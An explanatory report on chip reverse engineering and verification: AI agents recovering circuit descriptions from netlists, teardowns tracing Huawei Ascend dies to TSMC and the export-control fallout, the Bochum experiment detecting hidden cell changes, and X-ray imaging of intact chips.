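Chipworks' software could find standard cells and repeated sub-circuits in 2009, but people had to interpret them. Researchers have been trying to automate that interpretation ever since. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides the analysis of a netlist into four steps: grouping the gates, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm the groups carry out together, and interpreting that algorithm in context. Most of the research concerns the first two steps. For the fourth, the review found only manual analysis by experts, and it concluded that end-to-end automation "remains elusive".

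The review last searched for papers in December 2025, and AI agents have improved quickly since then. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a system that takes netlists stripped of all names and tries to recover RTL, the readable code in which engineers describe a circuit's registers and the operations between them. The system divides a netlist into pieces, has AI agents rewrite each one, and keeps only the rewrites that a formal checker proves equivalent to the original. A literal copy of the gates would also pass this check, so the paper counts a run as successful only if it removed more than 60% of the netlist's basic logical operators. The system succeeded with 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. With a cheap model, the median run cost less than a dollar.

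In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered equivalent high-level descriptions of all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. Their method covers only combinational circuits, whose outputs depend solely on their present inputs, so it would not cover the encryption chip, which has registers and memory.

Another test, in *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), started one step closer to the physical chip, with a layout file. The file described a small circuit for softmax, a calculation common in AI models, and its internal names had been removed. In under ten minutes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 extracted a netlist, corrected an error in its own extraction, and wrote a description that matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

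Older kinds of machine learning have handled much larger netlists, but on narrower tasks. In *RELIC-GNN*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for state registers, which track the step that a control circuit has reached. Their largest netlist had 113,432 registers, ten of them state registers. The program found all ten within 16 hours, but its precision was 0.58%, so an analyst would still have to go through a shortlist of about 1,700 registers.

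| Circuit | Gates | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax circuit (Zhou and colleagues) | About 1,900 | Layout file | Matching description |
| Serial-bus controller (Efe and colleagues) | 4,909 | Netlist | Proven RTL in 1 of 4 runs |
| Encryption chip (Torrance and James) | 12,000 | Physical chips | Netlist that reproduced the recordings |
| Part of an Intel 80386 processor (Efe and colleagues, earlier version of the system) | 20,794 | Netlist | Proven RTL in 1 of 2 runs |
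| Digital-signature circuit (Pan and colleagues) | 1,318,598 | Netlist | Shortlist of possible state registers |

AI agents have thus produced a proven, readable description of a netlist with more gates than the chip Chipworks read, at a median cost of about $25 a run. Their task was somewhat easier, because their netlists came from design files and had no errors, while Chipworks had to make its own from photographs. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all published algorithms for netlist analysis assume an error-free netlist, an assumption they call unrealistic for a netlist recovered from a chip. Claude's repair of its own extraction is encouraging, but the missing information was still in the layout file, whereas a via lost during delayering can't be recovered from that sample.

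An inspector also needs to know whether the software has examined the circuit. Zhou and colleagues gave agents a specification and a circuit of about 2,000 cells with eight planted defects, told them how many there were, and asked for tests that would expose each one. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol passed in 3 of 5 valid runs from the netlist and 2 of 4 from the layout. In an earlier version of the task, a third of its actions had involved studying the netlist. After the researchers reworded the instructions, that fell to 2%, and the pass rate hardly changed. The model was mostly writing its own version of the circuit from the specification and comparing it in simulation with the circuit it had been given. This is a reasonable way to find departures from a specification, but it could easily miss an extra function that the specification does not mention. A real inspector also would not know how many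 defects to look for. The provider's safety filter stopped 7 of the model's 44 audit runs.

Published research on the physical side is further behind. Karadağ and colleagues found that most chip-imaging papers that gave a process node dealt with nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four covered 22 nm or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, in production since about 2022. Commercial labs can do more, but outsiders have trouble checking their work. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency cannot independently verify a contractor's results when the tools and data are proprietary. Academic work is not much easier to check. They tried to reproduce the main results of the papers that had released usable tools and data, and succeeded with seven.

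## Teardowns of Huawei chips and what they showed about export controls

Export controls often depend on which factory made a chip, which is a simpler question than what its circuits do. TSMC has been barred from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, since September 2020, so a TSMC die in a newer Huawei product is either old stock or a sign that someone has got around the rules. In 2024, TechInsights, an Ottawa lab, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators.

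### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its AI processor for analysis, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Huawei had published no documentation for the card or the chip, though it had reportedly been selling such systems to Chinese cloud companies since 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cites people familiar with the work as saying that the lab took apart "at least one" accelerator.

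Until then, most observers had assumed that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, made the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* had presented photographs of the die by an analyst called Kurnalsalts and described the die as "allegedly" SMIC's work. The photographs showed fewer cores than in the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. They were good evidence that Huawei had changed the design, but TSMC could still have manufactured the redesigned chip.

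The heise online article does not explain which features identified TSMC, and TechInsights' report was not public when the news broke. The lab had chips from both likely manufacturers to compare. It had already traced a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, to SMIC. It also sells a report on the original Ascend 910, *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis*, which attributes that chip to TSMC's N7+ process and covers its manufacturing cost, wiring layers and memory cells. TechInsights most likely identified the 910B's manufacturer by comparing those features.

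TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing it, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in early October 2024, according to *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024). TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the rules changed that year, and denied ever launching a 910B.

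Heise online gave three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using dies bought before the ban, TSMC might still have been making them, directly or through another company, or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. The first was plausible because Huawei had reportedly stockpiled chips worth billions of euros in 2020, and at the end of 2023 it released a laptop with processors that TSMC had made in 2020.

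The evidence for the second explanation came from outside the lab. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining equipment maker Bitmain, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the 910B (Freifeld and Potkin, *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*). TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo. Taiwan's economy ministry, which did not name the client, said that the firm had been a customer since before the 2020 deadline and had received no shipments since 11 October (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024).

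TSMC's statement and Huawei's could both be literally true if a third company placed the order. Sophgo's statement is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because it denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). The sources do not describe how anyone matched the order to the die, but TSMC was in the best position to do it because a contract chipmaker has its customers' layouts. TechInsights could identify the factory from the silicon, but if the customer was a front, it could not have found that customer's name there.

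Some specialists doubted that Huawei could have used a front to get its chips made by TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* called it "impossible" for Huawei to slip so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary. Heise online thought TSMC would have recognised the 910B as a relative of the Ascend 910 unless it had been extensively redesigned. Kurnalsalts's photographs suggest that the two chips were fairly different. By 2026, a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website stated as fact that an "intermediary shell entity" had been used.

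### What the US government did next

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers certain AI chips with designs of 7 nm or more advanced, The Korea Times (2024) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced broader rules in January 2025 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). It also added Sophgo and 15 other entities to the Entity List, a register of organisations that need special licences to receive controlled goods. The stated reasons included a "risk of diversion to Huawei", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

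Under the same rules, contract chipmakers had to presume that an advanced chip needed an export licence unless one of three conditions was met: a designer on an approved or authorised list attested that the chip was below the performance threshold; the chipmaker verified the final chip's transistor count and packaged it outside Macau and any country under a US arms embargo, such as China; or an approved packaging company verified the count. The last two conditions depended on a physical property of the chip, which a front company would find harder to misstate than the chip's intended use.

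TSMC itself came under investigation. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) compares the possible penalty with the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. According to Taiwan News, TSMC was cooperating and the department had not yet taken formal action. In a December 2025 letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, praised the department for "holding TSMC accountable", but the quoted passage does not mention a fine.

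The Trump administration then said it did not plan to enforce another chip regulation that the January rules referred to, and companies became unsure which parts of the January rules still applied, the journalist Alexandra Alper reported. In August 2026 the Select Committee on China published Moolenaar's request that the bureau make clear the chipmaker rule was still in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026). In November the bureau issued a new rule that narrowed the ways chipmakers can overcome the presumption for designers who are not on the lists, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chipmakers can no longer judge a design's performance from the customer's own specifications, and TSMC responded by pausing some shipments to Chinese designers, according to Morales's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export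 rules* (2026).

Moolenaar wrote that the chipmaker rule existed "to close the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo exploited". TSMC learned of that loophole because a private lab had bought a card and ground down the chip, though officials might eventually have discovered it through customs data or an informant.

### Why the factory is easier to identify than the function

Evidence of where a chip was made is spread over the whole die. A chipmaker forms millions of similar transistors in the same sequence of steps, so a few cross-sections can show the shape of the gates, the spacing of the wires and the materials of the thin films. An analyst looking for a backdoor, however, might have to examine every circuit on the chip.

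These features are also hard to disguise. They result from machines and recipes that a factory has spent years adjusting, and changing those features to resemble a rival's could ruin the chips. Written markings are less reliable. A part number on the package or a logo in the metal can help an analyst identify the product, but someone can remove or copy it, and a designer's logo does not identify the factory. Memory cells are more useful because contract chipmakers supply standard cells to their customers, so two companies with different designs may use the same cell from the same factory.

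The evidence of whether a chip was made in Taiwan or Shanghai also does not depend on its firmware, keys or settings, so a software update that changes what the accelerator does will not alter that evidence. The examiner does not need passwords or the maker's cooperation, and can work on a chip that no longer runs.

An examiner can trace a die to a factory only if the lab has already seen that factory's products, as with the copied game cartridges that Semiconductor Insights traced. The 910B was slightly harder to trace because SMIC had copied TSMC's earlier 7 nm technology, according to heise online, so the two factories' chips should be more alike than those of unrelated firms. A sceptic with only the microscope evidence could still have argued that the die was a better copy by SMIC. TSMC's response makes that very unlikely, because it reported the matter to two governments and cut off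 a customer, which it had little reason to do if it thought another company had made the die.

### The Ascend 910C and its memory

Teardowns of Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, gave a similar result. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses. In October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights said it had found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples and concluded that TSMC had made the dies.

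The parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix were high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies that sit next to the processor and supply it with data quickly. AI chips need a lot of HBM, so a country that can make good processors may still be unable to make good accelerators. The 910C used HBM2E, an older generation. According to a fuller text of the Bloomberg story, the two companies' parts were in different samples, so TechInsights would have found only one of the suppliers if it had opened just one of those samples.

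Both suppliers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. The age of the memory is consistent with that, since Huawei could have been using old stock, but someone could also have bought older memory much later and passed it on. The finding shows that Huawei still relied on foreign memory in these accelerators, which is useful to an export regulator even if the sale date is unknown.

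### Phone processors as evidence about Chinese factories

TechInsights traced the Kirin 9000S, the processor Huawei introduced in its Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, to SMIC. SMIC's 7 nm process does not use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns with machines that export controls have kept out of China. The teardown therefore showed that SMIC could produce working 7 nm chips for a product on general sale without those machines.

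Bloomberg's reporters took the TSMC die in the 910B as a sign that China was still struggling to make advanced chips reliably and in sufficient quantity. This is plausible, and the phone does not contradict it. A teardown examines a chip that passed the factory's tests, and gives no count of the ones that failed. Accelerator dies are also much larger than phone dies, so each is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is

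yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose that a factory has 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre. About 61% of its dies would work if each measured 1 square centimetre, but only 5% would work at 6 square centimetres. These numbers are only an illustration, not an estimate for SMIC. They show how a factory could supply phones comfortably and still be a poor source of AI chips.

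The chip research firm SemiAnalysis opened a teardown lab in 2026, and the first chip it examined there was a later phone processor, the Kirin 9030. The results were mixed evidence of Chinese progress. Luke James (2026) reported in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* that SMIC's newer N+3 process has a local metal pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than that of Intel's 18A process, but a transistor density 38% lower. At that density, a circuit with the same number of transistors needs about 1.6 times (1 / 0.62) as much silicon as it would on 18A.

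The two measurements are compatible because density depends on gate spacing and standard cell size as well as wire pitch, and 18A saves room by moving the power wiring to the back of the die. The pitch alone could make SMIC look ahead of Intel, but it does show how finely SMIC can now print, which a reader given only the density could miss.

A regulator would also want to know how SMIC printed wires so close together, and whether it had obtained an EUV machine. The finished pattern is weaker evidence of how a chip was made. Chipworks described the gates of Intel's Penryn correctly but seems to have misjudged the steps that produced them. A factory can often reach the same spacing by more than one process, so the pitch alone does not settle the question, though a lab may find traces that favour one explanation.

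The Kirin 9050 Pro came out in October 2026, and the technology reviewers Geekerwan took it apart. It uses what Huawei calls LogicFolding, a way of stacking one die on another that could fit more circuitry into the same footprint without finer printing. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that the teardown confirmed two dies, but that the lower one is mostly cache (fast memory close to the processor) and input and output circuits. Downing asks how much logic Huawei has really stacked. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, likens the result to 3D V-Cache, AMD's method of stacking extra memory with a processor. The teardown could test Huawei's marketing term because stacked dies and large blocks of memory are easy to recognise.

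### How many, by what route, and in which batches

None of this work could show how many TSMC dies reached Huawei. TrendForce reported that sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies, enough for 1 million 910Cs. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also gives a figure of more than 2 million and describes the purchases through front companies as alleged. Moolenaar's December 2025 letter gives the figure as "nearly three million chips".

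A teardown can help with one part of the estimate. CSIS's figures imply two dies in each 910C, and an analyst could confirm this by opening one. With 2 to 3 million dies, Huawei could build

2,000,000 / 2 = 1,000,000 to 3,000,000 / 2 = 1,500,000

accelerators, minus any dies that it had already used in 910Bs or lost in packaging. Particle News cites a plan for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At that rate the dies would last somewhere between 20 months and two and a half years, a large difference for anyone trying to forecast China's supply of AI chips. Opening more cards would not narrow the range. TSMC's shipping records could.

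A teardown may also be unable to show how a chip reached Huawei. Reuters could not determine how the chip got from TSMC to Huawei's product, even after its sources named Sophgo. A die sold legally in 2020 and one sold illegally in 2023 might look identical if the factory used the same process for both. To prove a violation, an investigator has to use invoices, emails and testimony to establish when TSMC made the die, who ordered it and what TSMC knew.

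A handful of cards also could not show who made the dies in all the others. SMIC might have made some 910Bs too, in which case Kurnalsalts could have photographed an SMIC die while TechInsights dissected one from TSMC. A single TSMC die was enough to start an investigation, because no TSMC die should have been there. Showing that every 910B contained one would take far more evidence, and the mixed memory in the 910C is a good reason not to assume it.

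### Who pays for teardowns, and who can check them

TechInsights sells access to its analyses by subscription. Early-access subscribers received the first 910C results in August 2025, more than five weeks before Bloomberg's story. TechInsights' *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* refers questions about price to the sales team. IEEE Spectrum's figure of $10,000 to $50,000 for a typical project dates from the run-up to 180 nm chips, so it is a poor guide to the cost of dissecting a 7 nm accelerator today.

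The time a lab needs is also hard to judge from these cases. TechInsights' August notice gives the date the first 910C analyses were complete, but not the date the chip arrived. The delay before anyone examines a chip may matter more for policy. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, and TSMC heard about the die in autumn 2024. By then, even a lab that could identify the factory in an afternoon would have been too late to stop most of the shipments, if CSIS's sources are right about the total.

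Teardown labs have mixed incentives because they sell to the chip industry. Their customers include chip companies whose engineers can recognise a bad measurement, so a lab that made many mistakes would lose business. But a lab could also hesitate to embarrass a large client whose product it is examining. There is no sign that this happened with the 910B. TechInsights took its finding to TSMC first, which gave TSMC time to prepare a response but also led it to notify the Commerce Department before the story was public.

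At first, outsiders had little evidence about the 910B beyond news stories in which unnamed people described a private report, and they could not inspect its images or measurements. For Penryn, by contrast, Chipworks had published enough for others to dispute its numbers. The public case for the 910B finding became strong mainly because of TSMC's response. If a lab reported on a company that lacked records like TSMC's, or that had a reason to stay silent, readers would have to judge the report without that corroboration.

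A second lab can supply some of the missing check, because anyone who can buy the product can repeat the work. TechInsights tore down Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone and concluded that its Kirin 9030 Pro was made on SMIC's N+3 process, the same process that SemiAnalysis reported for the Kirin 9030. The two firms compete for readers and have no obvious reason to protect each other's mistakes. SemiAnalysis is also a commercial publisher and keeps much of its work behind a paywall. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), which is part of that paywalled work, benchmarks the computing and memory performance of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR. Such benchmarks need a working chip, so a lab that wants to know both how an accelerator performs and who made it has to run the benchmarks before grinding the chip down, or buy a second one.

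## An experiment in finding hidden changes on four chips

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. Unlike the signs of which factory made a chip, it might occupy just one spot among millions. To find it, an inspector usually has to compare the manufactured chip, place by place, with a reference layout, which is a trusted copy of the intended layout.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in May 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works. A red team made small secret changes, and a blue team had to find them. Most of the researchers worked in Bochum, Germany, and the country's Federal Criminal Police Office took part, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The researchers published their images, design files and software, so outsiders can check the work.

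### Changing the plans instead of the chips

The four chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm process nodes. Thorben Moos had designed several chips during doctoral research in Bochum and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and their design files. Because nobody can build a Trojan into a finished chip, Moos altered the design files instead. The blue team received files that differed from each chip in ten places.

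A comparison shows the same mismatch whether the chip or the file was changed. For example, a working cell on the chip where the file shows an empty one could mean that a factory added the cell or that Moos deleted it from the file.

Each file contained four "added" cells and six "replaced" ones, according to the dataset's record, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. One slide from the researchers' talk reverses the two numbers, but the talk's results table matches the record. An added cell was a logic cell on the chip where the altered file listed a filler cell, which is nearly blank and fills the gap between working cells. A replaced cell was a logic cell of one type where the file listed another type of the same size. Moos chose the positions at random. Across the four chips, 40 of the 3,410,580 cells differed from the files, or about one in 85,000.

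Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is trustworthy and that any tampering happens in the factory or in transit. That assumption suits a company that designs its own chips and distrusts its manufacturer. A regulator who distrusts the designer would also have to check the layout itself, because a chip that matches its layout perfectly could still contain something the designer hid there.

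### Photographing the cells from the back

Standard cells are at the bottom of a chip, under all the metal wiring. The blue team reached them from the back, so it did not have to remove the metal layers first. It milled the chip, etched away silicon with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. In the images, vias appear as bright round spots against grey insulation and dark silicon, and most cell types have their own pattern of spots.

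Imaging the 65 nm chip alone took 4,225 pictures, which software stitched into one. The blue team then had to lay the design file over the stitched picture. The picture was a mirror image because it was taken from behind, and small stitching errors had stretched it into a slight trapezoid, so the team had to correct the perspective as well as the position and scale. Once the two lined up, the software cut out a separate picture of every cell.

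To find added cells, the software looked for vias where the file listed filler, since filler cells have almost none. To find replaced cells, it took one cell of each type as a template and compared it with every other cell that had the same label. A further check compared only the vias, which helped separate cell types that looked alike.

These checks need little information from the chip's designer. The public design files contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label, but they are enough to reproduce the results with *ChipSuite*, emsec's published software. An inspector could use such a file to check that cells with the same label look the same, without learning what any of them does. A chipmaker unwilling to share its full layout might agree to share a file like this.

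### Detections, misses and false alarms

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
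| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Added cells were easier to find because any via in a spot that should be empty is suspicious.

Of the 517 false alarms, 360 came from the 28 nm chip. The university's article gives a figure of 500 in a passage about the three chips with larger nodes, but those chips had only 157.

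The detection rates come from small samples. On the three larger nodes, the blue team found all 18 replaced cells, but a method that catches 85% of such changes would still find all 18 about once in 19 tries (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). Finding three out of six at 28 nm is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%. Choosing the cells at random also made the test easier than a real search might be, since many of the swapped cells looked quite different from each other and a real attacker would have reason to choose more carefully.

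### Why the smallest node was hardest

Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips, and at 28 nm a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells. The 28 nm images were also noisier, with less contrast between the vias and their surroundings. Steffen Becker, who led the university's part of the work, pointed out that some electron microscopes are built specifically for imaging chips, and that working in a clean room would help too.

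Better pictures would not have solved everything, however. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out how much of the difficulty came from the photography and how much from the cells themselves. For each type of cell they lined up 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, so that a flaw in one copy dropped out. They then compared types that had the same width but different functions, using the score

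similarity = vias with a match in the other cell / all vias in both cells

If two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of these match, the score is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three larger nodes and 0.50 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cell types at 28 nm scored exactly 1, so the researchers could not tell them apart by their vias. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each and the 65 nm chip had none.

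Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even more alike on newer nodes. That is plausible, since chipmakers have been packing cells into tighter, more regular patterns. But the dataset has only one cell library for each node, so some of the difference could be specific to this 28 nm library.

A chip's designer can avoid the problem by excluding all the cell types in the five matching pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for a small 28 nm processor design, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An AI chipmaker that wanted outsiders to be able to inspect its products could do the same, although the increases might be different on a large GPU. The designer has to do this before manufacture, so it would not help with chips already in use.

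The 2026 team also repeated the search for replaced cells using the positions of the vias, and found all 24, including the three that the first team had missed. Presumably none of Moos's random swaps involved an identical pair. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because the software mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two.

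An inspector who used the better method for each chip would have had 138 false alarms for replaced cells and no misses. But that choice benefits from hindsight, and so does the new method to some extent. Three people, including Moos, worked on both papers, so the repeat was not a blind test.

### What an analyst does with the false alarms

In the original test the software flagged 37 real differences and 517 false ones. The share of flags that were real was therefore

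37 / (37 + 517) ≈ 6.7%

or about one in 15. On the 28 nm chip it was 7 out of 367, or one in 52. The software was not careless: it wrongly flagged only 0.015% of the cells. But real changes were rarer still, so most of what it flagged was innocent.

A person has to check each flag. ChipSuite can display each suspect cell for an analyst to dismiss or save with a keypress. If each cell took a minute, reviewing all 554 would take about nine hours, much less than the 146 hours the team spent taking the images.

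An AI accelerator would be a much larger job. Suppose that half of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 are in standard cells, with eight transistors in each. That makes 5 billion cells, and at the 28 nm chip's rate the software would raise

5,000,000,000 × 360 / 1,467,851 ≈ 1.2 million

false alarms. At a minute each, they would take one person about ten working years. Using the 2026 method for the replaced cells would cut this to about three years. Photographing a die of 600 square millimetres at the speed of the 28 nm test would occupy one microscope for two and a half years. These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the method would work as well on a much newer node, which is optimistic. Still, a government could shorten the work with more staff and faster microscopes, so the amount of labour alone does not rule out an inspection.

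Some flags take longer than a minute to resolve. When dust covers a cell, the analyst can see why the software flagged it but can't see the cell itself. The researchers could count these cases as false alarms because they knew where the real changes were. An inspector wouldn't know that, so they would have to treat the cell as unread and look at the same spot on another chip, though the two chips might not be identical.

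An analyst can reduce the number of flags by making the software less sensitive, but will then miss more real changes. Dorschel and colleagues suggest ranking the cells instead. The software sorts them by how well the label in the file fits compared with the best alternative, and the analyst starts with the worst fits and continues until time runs out. This gives the fewest misses for a given amount of work. The ranking gives no stopping point, because in a real inspection the analyst does not know how many changes there are, or whether there are any.

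On an untampered chip every flag is false, so the inspector reports finding nothing. The value of that report depends on how often the inspector misses real changes. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes about checking secure processors, proposes hiding some deliberately altered chips among the samples to catch inspectors who do not do the work. The manufacturer would have to make those chips. Moos's method is cheaper, because whoever supplies the reference layout could put a few false entries in it and reveal them afterwards.

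### Wiring, newer nodes and chips without a reference

The blue team looked only at the cell layer, so it would not have noticed a change in the wiring above. To check the wires, an inspector has to delayer the chip, unless X-ray methods become practical for this. Software then has to trace the wires in the images. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to do this on images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, the newest from a 20 nm node. They counted broken connections, false connections, missed wires and invented wires as errors. The error rate was 0.72% on chips used in training and 5.53% on other chips, compared with 4.44% and 22.25% for the best earlier method they could reproduce.

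That is a large improvement, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar chip should expect a rate closer to the higher figure, and a tracing error can look just like tampering. A reference layout would help because it shows where each wire should be.

The four chips were also much older designs than current accelerators, which are made on nodes named 5 nm and below. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that current nodes "cannot be properly verified", which probably understates what the best-equipped labs can do. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, describe a way to prepare whole 10 nm chips. They thin the silicon from the back to less than 5 micrometres, remove the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors, and then take off the wiring layers with a beam of argon ions. The layers are so thin that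 operators must detect very precisely where each one ends. But the article is about sample preparation and gives no detection rate for hidden changes, and no public test like the Bochum one exists for a chip that new.

*DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026), a more recent detection study, does little to fill the gap. The researchers used an AI model to recover the shapes in the gate layer of a microprocessor from a small connected device. Like Moos, they changed the reference rather than the chip. The model detected about 91% of simulated additions and 97% of simulated deletions. They do not name the chip's node or report how many false alarms there were, and their images cover a square 156 micrometres wide, less than 0.2% of the die. They write that the process would scale easily to 16, 7 and 2 nm chips because their microscope can resolve 1 nm. However, they did not test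 this, and resolution was only one of the difficulties at 28 nm.

Some published alterations leave the ordinary layout unchanged, so an inspector who compares only shapes would miss them. Other kinds of imaging can reveal some of these alterations. Dorschel and colleagues point to electron-microscope methods that show differences in doping. They expect good images of this kind to be expensive across a whole die, and recommend them as an extra check where the stakes justify the cost. DiBattista and colleagues use a related method, voltage contrast, on 10 nm chips before they start removing the wiring. It shows the large doped regions that distinguish one kind of transistor from the other. They were not looking for tampering, and a method that shows large regions might not show a change to a single transistor.

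All the detection results above depend on a reference. Without one, interpretation "becomes subjective and error-prone", according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026). An export regulator who has bought an accelerator on the open market would normally not have one, because only the designer and the factory have the layout.

Software can replace part of what is missing. In *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, Zhu, Wilson and colleagues recover a chip's library of standard cells from the images alone. They report that their method recognised cells at rates of 100% and 92.78% in tests that included an encryption circuit. Recognising the cells gives an analyst a start on the netlist, but the analyst still has to work out which cells should not be there.

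An inspector with no layout could also compare two chips of the same model, which could expose a change made to only one of them. The comparison would not expose a change to the design or the factory's masks, because both chips would have it.

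## X-ray and infrared imaging of chips left whole

The Bochum researchers destroyed every chip they imaged, as Chipworks and TechInsights had before them. A destroyed chip can't run a self-test or sign an attestation, and an inspector can't return it to its data centre. Physicists in Switzerland have tried to image chips without destroying them by using X-rays from a machine the size of a building, and a hardware designer in Singapore has tried infrared light and a modified camera. Both call their methods non-destructive, but the two methods treat the chip very differently.

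### How scattered X-rays become an image

X-rays go much deeper into a chip than an electron microscope's beam does, and their wavelength is short enough to reveal details a few nanometres across. But no available X-ray lens can focus that finely, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. His group at the institute (PSI) therefore uses ptychography, in which a computer works out the image from the way the chip scatters the X-rays.

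The X-rays come from PSI's Swiss Light Source, which accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and bends their paths with magnets. The waves in the beam are in step with one another, like those in laser light. When the beam hits a small spot on the chip, the wires and other materials scatter it, and the scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others. A detector behind the chip records the resulting pattern of bright and dark bands. For two small objects a distance *d* apart,

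spacing of the bands ≈ λ × *L* / *d*

where λ is the wavelength and *L* is the distance to the detector. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, give a wavelength of 0.21 nm and a distance of about 7 metres for the first measurements. Two objects 100 nm apart would then produce bands about 15 millimetres apart, which a detector can easily record. The smaller the detail, the wider it spreads its pattern.

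Many different structures could produce the same pattern, because the detector records how bright the X-rays are but not how far each wave is out of step. The researchers therefore move the sample by less than the width of the spot, record another pattern, and repeat until overlapping spots cover the whole region. Each part of the chip then contributes to several patterns, and the software adjusts its image of the chip until the image accounts for all of them.

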